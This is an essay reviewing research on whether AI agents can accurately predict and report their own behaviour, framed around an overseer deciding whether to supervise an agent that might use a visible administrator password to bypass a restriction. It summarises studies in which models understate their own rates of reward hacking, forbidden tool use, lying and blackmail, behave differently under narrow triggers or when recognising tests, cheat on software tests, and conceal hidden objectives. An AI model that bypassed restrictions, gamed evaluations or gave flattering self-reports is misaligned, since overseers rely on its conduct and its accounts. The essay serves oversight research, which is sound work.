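The training also carried over poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On a test of how much models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o's score for predicting its own next words rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its overall score rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. Binder and colleagues say their tasks have no practical use, since anyone can find out how a model responds to a short prompt by running it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that later evidence is mixed. Blandfort and Pawar tested behaviour rates instead of single short responses and found no signal specific to the model being asked.

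### Dispositions that the training data never names

The overseer cares more about a standing tendency to get around obstacles than about one response. Betley and colleagues (2025) created standing tendencies in models by fine-tuning them on examples of a behaviour, without describing it in words, and then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model trained to make risky choices, which described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example, in which a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

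Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on openly available models. They asked direct questions, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. When the fine-tuning could adjust every layer, the models' self-descriptions matched their trained behaviour in 100% of responses about risk and 82% of responses about code. In a third setting, they trained models to steer a person into saying a secret word. When asked about the word, the models gave answers that matched their training in 72% of responses for one word and 68% for another.

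Adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. One objection is that the vector pushes the model towards risk in everything it writes, including what it writes about itself, so the model isn't examining itself at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets a related result as a sign of a genuine introspective mechanism. But self-reports can be useful to an overseer even without introspection. If the same internal feature makes an agent bypass restrictions and say that it does, the report is still evidence of the behaviour.

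The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how strong such evidence could be. A steering vector learned from insecure code led the model to give the matching self-description in 87% of responses, whereas vectors learned from risky choices did so in at most 22%. Suppose the overseer's question separated dangerous agents from harmless ones equally well. A denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.13/0.78, or about 0.17, and would lower her estimate of the risk from 5% to 0.9%, far below the 4.8% threshold for supervising. An admission would raise her estimate from 5% to about 17%.

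Those figures may not apply to the weekend job, because the researchers had trained one strong tendency into each model and had not trained the models to hide it. The tendencies were also separate inside the network, where the vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. This suggests that she should ask about the specific conduct she fears, since a general question about the agent's caution may not reveal it.

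Models find it harder to report a tendency that appears only in rare conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites later work in which models had severely limited ability to describe learned behaviours that appeared only after a narrow trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a range of behaviours into models, some with triggers, and asked general questions, such as whether the models had any unusual characteristics. Without special training in reporting, models of three sizes described the right behaviour less than 10% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues may have found high rates partly because asking "risk or safety?" indicates which tendency to report. The weekend agent may bypass a restriction only when it is blocked, nobody can approve an exception and a password is within reach. That combination works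 much like a narrow trigger, so the agent's denial deserves less weight than the figures for risk and insecure code would suggest.

Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reports a result that is harder to explain by general knowledge about AI systems. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of the options. The models could then report these weights without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from knowing how AI models usually behave, though an outsider who watched enough of the choices could have estimated them. The result supports asking an agent about its behaviour when records of that behaviour are scarce, but is less informative about what to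 do when they are plentiful.

### Explanations that help others predict

A model's explanation of a past answer may also help predict its future behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

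Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 71.2% to 81.4%. This was 10.3 of a possible 28.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of about 36%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

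To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five model families, even when the outside model was stronger, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. The advantage was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalised gain. In the GPT-5 family, own explanations achieved 35.9% and outside explanations 31.7%. Across the families, outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of own explanations. If predictors start at about 70% accuracy, as they did in the main experiment, the model's own explanations add roughly one percentage point of accuracy beyond what outside explanations provide.

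Training might make the advantage larger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to explain their internal workings did so more accurately than other models could, including more capable ones. They also needed only 0.8% as many examples to match a method that looks up the most similar known example. An outside predictor might eventually catch up with more data, but an overseer with a few dozen staged trials would not have enough.

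How much an explanation helps also depends on how well its recipient predicts without it. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. An overseer who already has a good outside forecast should expect the agent's explanation to improve it less.

Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

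Moral dilemmas of this sort produced the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, 6.0% on average, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. A choice between respecting a restriction and finishing the job is arguably more like a moral dilemma than a diabetes prediction. The models also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons in these tasks, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how far the results apply when a model has one. They caution that an average gain may not be enough assurance in safety-critical settings. On the weekend job, where a bypass is twenty times as bad as unnecessary supervision, the overseer would need to know how often such an explanation would lead her to leave the agent unsupervised when she shouldn't.

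## The case for treating self-predictions as forecasts about AI systems in general

An agent that has never moved an archive can still sensibly predict what it would do with a locked folder, because its training text describes how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar argue that nearly everything useful in such a prediction comes from this general knowledge. They argue that pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) gives every model much the same picture of AI assistants, and that neither pretraining nor later training on human preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. If so, the overseer should treat the agent's "I would not" like the same forecast from any other model with that general knowledge, and correct it for the agent's bias in its own favour.

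A model's prediction of its own behaviour can be useful even if it is only a forecast about AI systems in general. If AI agents mostly behave alike, a good general forecast will be right about most of them. But this also means a model can predict its own behaviour correctly without using any information specific to itself. To find out whether it used such information, someone has to compare its prediction with a general forecast made without reference to that model.

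### Nine evaluations and fifteen forecasts

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models do certain things under a range of conditions, and compared fifteen methods of predicting those rates. Their nine evaluations cover:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving way when a user disputes a correct answer
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points (reward hacking)
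- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy for an insistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when an agent's goals are under threat

The test pool contains nine models from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized, and three are frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model was tested both with and without written reasoning, which brings the total to twelve entries.

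A low correlation between predicted and measured rates can mean that the forecast is bad or that the measurements are noisy. Each rate in the airline evaluation comes from only eight episodes, so an estimate of a true 30% rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster would reach given the noise, for each model on each evaluation. Of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, they dropped six in which measurement error made up more than half of the variation and nine more in which the model never showed the behaviour being measured, leaving 93.

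They also guarded against choosing a method that looked best by chance. For eight of the evaluations, they chose each method's wording and settings on a development set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored a separate test set once. The ninth, on blackmail and similar conduct, had no development set and used settings from the others. Of the thirteen outcomes they had specified in advance, nine held on the test set, one held in part and three failed.

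### One model and its exam subjects

The sycophancy evaluation, in which a user disputes the model's correct exam answers, shows how the comparison works. The test set has 23 subjects.

Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, and it said zero for every subject. They also asked it how often a capable AI assistant would do so, and in their illustrative case it again said zero. They then showed Llama the exact questions with the user's objection and asked for a prediction on each. These predictions correlated +0.20 with the measured rates at which it changed its answers.

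The other models' average rate of giving way in each subject correlated +0.37 with Llama's, and computing that average required no questions to Llama. Someone who wanted to know where Llama was likely to give way would have done better to look up how other models behaved than to ask Llama.

### Taking the model out of the question

The same pattern appears in the averages over all models and evaluations.

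| Forecast | Information supplied | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Model's answer about capable AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| Model's answer about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
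| Model's answer about itself | Exact test items | +0.24 |
| Model's answer about capable AI agents in general | Exact test items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | Exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No question to any model | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped models considerably. The generic report did as well as the self-prediction (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so asking models about themselves did not help, and any advantage for the self-prediction is probably small.

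The two rows with measured rates come closest to a direct test of privileged access, because the model and the outsider have the same data. Claude Sonnet 4, the outsider, did better, but it might just be better at reading such records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six, including its own, and predict the rest of each model's behaviour. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

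The +0.35 in the table makes self-knowledge look worse than it is, because averaging many answers cancels some of their individual errors. If ten answers each correlate 0.25 with behaviour and 0.46 with one another, their average correlates 0.35 with behaviour. Comparing single answers is fairer. A model's item-informed predictions correlated +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with another model's, a self-advantage of 0.02.

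A defender of privileged access could object that a model asked what capable agents would do with a particular exam question might work out its own response and report that. Its predictions about itself and about capable agents would then be equally accurate because both drew on self-knowledge. There was a sign of this in the development data, where the smaller models' predictions of how another named model would do on exam questions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than that model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar accept that this is privileged information of a kind. But if models relied on it heavily, their predictions would fit their own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour, and on the test set the self-advantage for exam accuracy was only +0.03.

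The researchers also tested whether a model's answer shifts in the right direction when the question asks about "you" instead of "a typical capable assistant". For example, if a model gives way more often than others in law and can predict this, its answer about itself in law should be higher than its generic answer. Across four versions of the test, the correlation between this shift and the model's actual departure from the average was between −0.03 and +0.05, and every interval included zero.

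Given a description of the evaluation with a forbidden tool, every model predicted that it would never use the tool. In the test conditions, GPT-5.5 (with and without reasoning) and Claude Sonnet 5 (with reasoning) never did, but the other configurations used it about 42% of the time on average. An overseer could not have used these predictions to tell which configurations would avoid the tool.

### What the answer adds to other models' records

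For an overseer who already knows how other models behave, the relevant figures are Blandfort and Pawar's partial correlations. These are +0.04 for a prediction from a description, with an interval that includes zero, and +0.12 for an item-informed prediction, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.20.

The partial correlation of +0.12 sounds larger than it is. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a forecast explains, so other models' average behaviour, at +0.53, explains about 28% and leaves 72% unexplained. The square of the partial correlation is the share of this remainder that the self-prediction explains:

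added share = 0.12² × (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.010

The total rises from about 28% to 29%, and the correlation of the combined forecast with behaviour from 0.53 to 0.54.

This calculation is only illustrative, because both inputs are averages over very different cases. The correlation with other models' behaviour runs from −0.09 for breaking airline policy to +0.89 for reward hacking, and squaring an average can give a much smaller number than averaging the squares. If the partial correlation were +0.44 in one evaluation and −0.20 in another, it would average +0.12, but the average of the squares would be about eight times the square of that average. The overseer could use that extra information only if she knew in advance which evaluations had a negative partial correlation.

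The positive result came mostly from two evaluations. For sycophancy, the partial correlation was +0.21, which by the same calculation raises the explained variation from about 45% to 47%. For demographic bias, it was +0.15, which raises the explained variation from about 10% to 12%. Even these gains may not come from self-knowledge, because a prediction can capture something the other models' average misses in other ways, such as through a better general understanding of the questions.

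Blandfort and Pawar also tried combining the two forecasts. In the development data, an equally weighted combination had an average correlation of +0.51. A combination with weights fitted to past results reached +0.56, about the same as the forecast based only on other models' behaviour on the same evaluations. An overseer who had to fit her own weights would therefore have gained little or nothing on average from including the self-prediction.

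These small gains would mean less if models hardly differed from one another, since there would be little for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / noise ceiling)²

For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the share is 44%. The share was about 4% for exam accuracy, where most models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for breaking airline policy. A model that shows no self-knowledge about its exam results has therefore missed very little.

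The airline evaluation, which is the one most like the weekend job, is more informative, but its results are less clear. Other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's own behaviour there (correlation −0.09). Item-informed predictions scored +0.11 when they were about the model itself and −0.09 when they were about agents in general. This difference could be noise, because with only seven test conditions per model, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.41, and averaging over models that faced the same seven conditions removes only part of this noise. Other models' answers about themselves also scored higher than the model's own, at +0.24. These results suggest that neither the agent nor a general forecaster could predict with much accuracy which restrictions the agent would break.

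### The flattering shift

Asking a model about "you" rather than about capable AI agents in general does change the rate it predicts. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models working from a description predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than for agents in general, with an interval from 11 to 19. When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking models about themselves raised the prediction by 7 points, so they don't simply give lower numbers for themselves.

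The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the predictions made from a description. A negative number means the predictions were too low on average.

| Evaluation | About itself | About AI agents in general | Flattering shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to a user | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 | −6 |
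| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 |

Suppose the weekend agent predicts that it would bypass restrictions in 5% of blocked jobs. Adding back 15 points gives 20%, but this only matches what a generic report would have been, and most of the generic reports were also too low. Models' answers about themselves were too low by about 22 points on average across the six evaluations, and by 2 to 42 points on individual ones, so the corrected figure could reasonably be anywhere from 7% to 47%. In the reward hacking evaluation, the answers about themselves were nearly right on average and the generic ones were far too high, so removing the shift there would have made the forecast worse.

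Models also seem to interpret the two questions differently. Blandfort and Pawar found that they tend to answer "would you" with a policy ("I would not") and the question about AI assistants in general with a frequency. In a comparison of wordings on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers to "would you" were exactly zero, against 49% of the answers to the general question.

Models can deny misbehaviour more strongly when a question names it explicitly. One small Gemini model at first predicted, on average, that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to zero after it read a description of the test that called this picking the wrong answer for points. An overseer who asks about "bypassing a security restriction" may therefore get a lower estimate than one who describes the folder, the error message and the script.

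A model might know how often it engages in a sensitive behaviour but be reluctant to say so. The researchers tested this with a method from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave models a list of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in, so a model could answer without admitting to any particular one. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gave an estimate of its rate. Across four evaluations, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' actual behaviour, so the method revealed no hidden self-knowledge.

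Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis of the flattering shift after seeing the test results, and they describe it as exploratory. They had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates, and the models did so in all eight evaluations the prediction covered.

### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than smaller models do. They compared the two groups on the four evaluations where most frontier models still showed enough variation, which covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, sycophancy and reward hacking. When models worked from a description, the correlation between their answers about themselves and their behaviour was 0.02 higher for frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When they saw the exact items, the average correlation was +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller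 ones.

This result doesn't rule out an effect of scale. The researchers had planned to claim that any advantage was smaller than 0.05 if the data supported it, but the interval was too wide. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give answers from a description that better predicted their behaviour (a correlation of +0.48). A correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, but a larger group might show a trend.

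The improvements that appeared were not specific to the model answering. Written reasoning raised the correlation of item-informed self-predictions by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it raised the correlation of the same models' generic reports by 0.26 and 0.28. Frontier models' predictions also fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted their own. A more capable agent may therefore give its overseer a better forecast of AI agents in general, but not one that is more specific to that agent.

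### Grammar and temperature

Predicting behaviour rates is demanding, because a model has to sum up what it does in many situations. Two studies from 2025 tested whether models have privileged access to much simpler facts about themselves.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word choice. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can learn which of two sentences it favours by comparing their probabilities, or they can ask it which is better English. The study measured the strength of the preference both ways for each pair of sentences, then checked how well a model's answers tracked its own probabilities and how well they tracked another model's.

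Because similar models agree more, a model's answers should track its own probabilities better than those of a very different model, even without introspection. The pool of models therefore included versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. If a model has privileged access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than those of another version.

In the grammar experiment, the models usually chose the correct sentence whether judged by their answers or their probabilities, but no correlation between the two exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities slightly less well than would be expected from how similar the models' probabilities were. A second experiment, in which models chose which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. It used four sets of 1,000 items, including some nonsense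 texts so that models could not agree merely because both knew the right answer.

Song and colleagues suggest that the advantage Binder and colleagues found may have come from fine-tuning or from differences between the models being compared. They also doubt that models are examining themselves when they correctly describe their own insecure code, since the training text may already link such code with descriptions of it. This explanation cannot apply to the models that reported randomly chosen decision weights. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might still give a positive result.

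In the second study, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a modest form of introspection because the temperature had influenced the answer through the sentence.

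*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares self-reports that fail this test to waking a patient and showing them a thermometer. The patient can say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

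Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. The researchers then had models judge sentences written by other models, and a model was no better at judging its own temperature than another's.

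All of these judgements were no better than chance, so the comparison shows little more than that the models had no useful information about temperature. The first result is more relevant to the overseer. A model can give a confident, plausible answer about itself by drawing on what people write about systems like it. The weekend agent's "I would not" could likewise come from the many texts in which a well-behaved assistant respects access controls.

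Neither study trained its models to report on themselves, but training doesn't always produce an advantage either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Training made each model much better at judging whether claims about its own behaviour were true, but the other model judged those claims just as well after training on the first model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from the research as a whole that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

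### Gaps in the evidence

Blandfort and Pawar provide the least evidence about the models that an overseer would most like to trust. If a model never misbehaved in an evaluation, they had to leave it out of the correlations for that evaluation because there was no variation to predict. This excluded GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from the blackmail correlations. These models may be disposed to behave safely, or they may have recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. Blandfort and Pawar could not detect evaluation awareness. If it lowered the measured rates of misbehaviour, a model's accurate prediction about ordinary use could appear wrong.

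The estimates for individual evaluations are also imprecise, since each model had only 7 to 33 test conditions. In evaluations with long interactions, item-informed predictions used only the opening state, so even a model with self-knowledge may predict poorly because long exchanges are hard to foresee. The clearest evidence against privileged access therefore comes from short exchanges, whereas the weekend job has thousands of steps.

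Recording a self-prediction as a single number may also leave out the conditions it depends on. An agent might be able to predict that it would use the password only if nobody could approve an exception, but the study would record "5%". Accurate conditional predictions would help the overseer, but these experiments don't show whether models can make them.

One limitation probably favours the generic view. The evaluations are public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. That should have made the questions easier, but the models still did poorly.

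### What to ask instead

Blandfort and Pawar advise against taking any reassurance from an agent's statement that it would not do something. They recommend that an overseer who can't test the agent directly ask it about capable AI agents in general, or use measurements from a similar model. For example, the overseer could give the agent the full Saturday log, including the script with the password, and ask how many of 100 capable agents in that position would use the password.

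Using generic reports would reduce bias but not improve overall accuracy. Item-informed generic reports were too low by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for self-predictions. Their mean absolute error was still 24 points, against 23 for self-predictions, because their overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out in the average. The two kinds of report also often rank situations differently, so they differ by more than the bias in self-predictions. When the overseer's main concern is leaving a dangerous agent unsupervised, a forecast that isn't biased towards predicting safe behaviour is still preferable.

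Measurements from other models did better, with a mean absolute error of 18 points and almost no bias. But if nobody can stage the weekend job for this agent, staging it for five others won't be easier. The company may, however, have logs from earlier agents that met locked folders. An error of 18 points is still large when the overseer's threshold for supervising is 4.8%. Errors would presumably be smaller for behaviour that is rare in every model, but none of these methods has proved precise enough for her decision.

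As a substitute for a full test, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write short scenarios from a description of the situation, then ran the model under study in them and counted how often it misbehaved. On average this predicted behaviour poorly (a correlation of +0.14), but on the blackmail evaluation it was the best method, at +0.56. Showing the writer model the original scenarios lowered that correlation to +0.27, because it copied the email inbox format and left out the pressure that led models to misbehave. When it had only the description, it went straight to the decision. For the weekend job, the overseer might therefore learn more from a few rough simulations of a locked folder and a visible password than from asking the agent, though the evidence comes from seven model entries and one evaluation.

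## The case for relying only on reports trained and checked for accuracy

Blandfort and Pawar tested models as their developers had released them, after training that did little to reward accurate self-description. The people who rate a model's answers can check a date or a sum, but they rarely know what the model would do with a locked folder, so they can't reward it for predicting this correctly. Few forecasters become good without learning how their forecasts turned out, so people who hold the third view think that poor self-predictions from these models are weak evidence of how well a model could predict its own behaviour after training on the task.

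On this view, the overseer should give "I would not" a likelihood ratio of 1 until someone has trained the agent's reports for accuracy and tested them on behaviour not used in the training. Until then, her estimate stays at 5%, and she supervises the job.

### A proposal about consciousness

The idea of training models to report accurately on themselves began in a debate about whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, wanted a way to find out whether a system is in pain or has desires. The usual method with people is to ask them, but Perez and Long thought current models' answers were useless, because a model may claim to be in pain only because it learned from text in which people say so, or deny it because raters preferred the denial. They proposed training models on questions about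 themselves whose answers can be checked, and then asking them questions whose answers can't be, such as whether they are in pain.

Some of their training questions are about the model's abilities, such as whether it can reach the internet or how well it would do with a scratchpad. Others are about its internal processes, such as which part of a prompt most influenced an answer. In one, the model has to predict its own response to a given question.

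One way to test whether the training carries over is to train the model without whole categories of question, then test it on those. If a model trained on questions about its uncertainty also correctly answers questions about its internal representations, it is more plausible that it can apply a concept like desire to itself. A suggested control is a copy of the model trained on similar questions about the world. For example, one copy might learn to state its own accuracy in a maths exam and the other the average accuracy in that exam. Comparing their later answers would show what training on questions about the model contributed, much as comparing a self-prediction with a generic report shows what the self-prediction adds.

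Perez and Long warned that rewarding a particular answer about consciousness teaches a model to give that answer whether or not it is true. They advised developers to discard such examples instead of rewarding or penalising them. By the same reasoning, a model whose raters always preferred "I would not bypass a security control" would learn to say so whether or not it was true. Perez and Long were not confident that their method would work and left the experiments to others.

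### A role that only describes

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a study from the research lab Transluce, applies the idea to oversight. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, a separate observer role that answers questions about what its assistant role does. The two roles share the same weights, so the observer can draw on whatever the assistant computes from a conversation. The researchers rewarded the observer only for accuracy, whereas the assistant's earlier training also rewarded pleasing people. The assistant never sees the questions put to the observer or its answers, so questioning the observer doesn't affect what the assistant does next.

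Training started with about 50,000 examples, half about predictions and half about hidden traits. For the predictions, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's responses to a prompt. Another model then wrote questions whose answers were true of at least four of the five, such as what phrase the assistant would begin with. The observer saw only the prompt and learned to give those answers.

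To build the hidden-trait set, the researchers told the assistant to adopt one of 500 traits, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and then deleted the instruction from the record. The observer learned to answer a reviewer's questions about the assistant's response, such as whether it did what the user had asked. About 15% of the training answers in this set mistakenly quoted a different response from the one the observer saw.

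Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy, then taught the observer to reason before answering. In one exercise, the observer read a conversation, learned how often a behaviour occurred in ten responses to it, and predicted how often the behaviour would occur after an edit to the prompt. Its reward was based on the Brier score. In the other exercise, it chose among descriptions of five responses to the same prompt, one from Qwen and four from other models. General knowledge of AI assistants helps little with this choice, because every option describes an AI assistant's response.

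This training could have changed the assistant as well. To limit such changes, the researchers alternated the training with on-policy distillation, in which the assistant writes responses to ordinary prompts and is trained to move its word probabilities back towards those of the original model. Afterwards, some of its scores on general benchmarks had risen and others had fallen, by at most 5.6 percentage points, though its responses had changed in other ways.

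### Reports on finished conversations

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that they had kept out of its training:

- giving way to a user's moral opinion
- giving a false answer after the user states a harmful purpose
- cheating on software tests
- claiming to be human or to have run code
- letting the consequences of an estimate affect the number

In every case, the observer answered a question about the exchange after the assistant had responded. The table gives the average AUROC over the five evaluations, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer without reasoning first.

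| Source of the report | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given the observer's training, with no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to interpret another's internal activations) | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
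| Inkling-Small, a larger outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Training for accuracy produced most of the improvement over asking the original assistant, since the trained assistant scored 0.877 without a separate role. The lead over honesty training is less certain, because a prompt asking the honesty-trained model for full disclosure raised its score to 0.884, and the evaluation on software tests has only forty items.

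The researchers take the low scores of Inkling-Small and Nemotron as evidence that the observer has privileged access, because both were trained on the same data as the observer but lacked the assistant's weights. (An appendix gives Inkling-Small at most 0.663, not 0.684.) But both did far worse than GLM-5.3, which had no observer training at all. When the assistant claimed to be human or to have run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 just by reading the transcript, while neither Inkling-Small nor Nemotron scored above 0.63. Those claims are visible in the transcript, so a lack of access to the weights can't explain the failure. The training probably suited these two models badly. GLM-5.3 is the fairer comparison, and the observer's advantage over it is about 0.08.

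Even that advantage depends on how the overseer gets the answer. To reproduce the 0.907, she would need the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "yes" and "no", which a provider may not reveal. When the observer reasoned and then stated a percentage, reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 that GLM-5.3, an outside model, scored in the same format.

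Suppose the weekend job is over, the server's log is missing and the overseer still puts the chance of a bypass at 5%. She sets the observer's threshold so that it wrongly flags 10% of harmless agents. If the scores of harmless and dangerous agents follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.907 means the observer would flag about 72% of the agents that bypassed a restriction. A clean report would then lower her estimate to 1.6%. Asking the assistant directly has an AUROC of 0.776, so a clean report from it would lower her estimate only to 3.3% on the same assumptions. On Friday evening, before the job starts, she has no transcript for the observer or the assistant to report on.

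Two of the evaluations come closer to a forecast. In one, the assistant has agreed with the user that someone behaved badly, and the observer must predict whether the assistant's verdict would change if the user had not given an opinion. In the other, the assistant has estimated a quantity, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes, and the observer must predict which way the estimate would move if a high number meant a donation to a bad cause. The observer scored 0.863 and 0.890 on these two evaluations, its largest gains over other methods. This is some evidence that the training improves knowledge of how the assistant would behave in altered circumstances, but the observer still had one of the assistant's actual responses to reason from.

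### Predictions before the assistant responds

An appendix to the same study reports a test of prediction in the strict sense, in which the model saw only a user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the response Qwen would give. The researchers checked the answers by sampling Qwen's responses. The test had 489 questions, in groups of five per prompt.

| Forecaster | Topic | First words | Firmness | Example named | Format | Overall |
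|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 78% | 71% | 67% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Observer | 70% | 63% | 65% | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 68% | 56% | 65% | 62% | 39% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62% | 53% | 51% | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Outside model trained on the observer's data | 57% | 47% | 36% | 31% | 45% | 43% |

The observer beat the original assistant by only five percentage points. If their errors were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about three points, so it could be partly luck. About three quarters of the gain came from questions about format, such as whether the answer would be a list. Training made no difference to how well the observer predicted whether the response would be definite or hedged, and the observer did slightly worse at predicting which example the response would use.

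The original assistant, by contrast, beat GLM-5.3 by ten points without any training in self-prediction. Its lead was largest in predicting which example it would name (62% against 35%), where knowing how AI assistants usually behave helps least. This supports the first view more than the third, because the assistant already had most of its knowledge about its next response before anyone trained it to report. The result also fits the findings of Binder and colleagues, whose questions were similarly small and close to the words of the response.

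The activation oracle did best. The test questions came from a dataset by the researchers who designed the oracle's training, which may have helped it, but the observer had also practised predicting Qwen's responses. An overseer with access to the model's internals might therefore get a better forecast by reading those internals with a tool than by asking the model in any role. For the weekend job, the test justifies little extra weight on a trained forecast, because five points of accuracy about formatting and first words is weak support for a prediction about an administrator's password.

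### Training a model to disclose what it was told to hide

A model can also fail to report information it has. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after being trained to admit simple factual errors, disclosed hidden objectives it had been told to conceal.

Li and colleagues trained the model on a small set of 770 short conversations, built from 385 school-level questions. The assistant answers correctly in half of the conversations and falsely in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The training covered both the answers and the honest replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them. It gave false answers to 39% of new questions and, when asked whether an answer was true, replied correctly 96% of the time.

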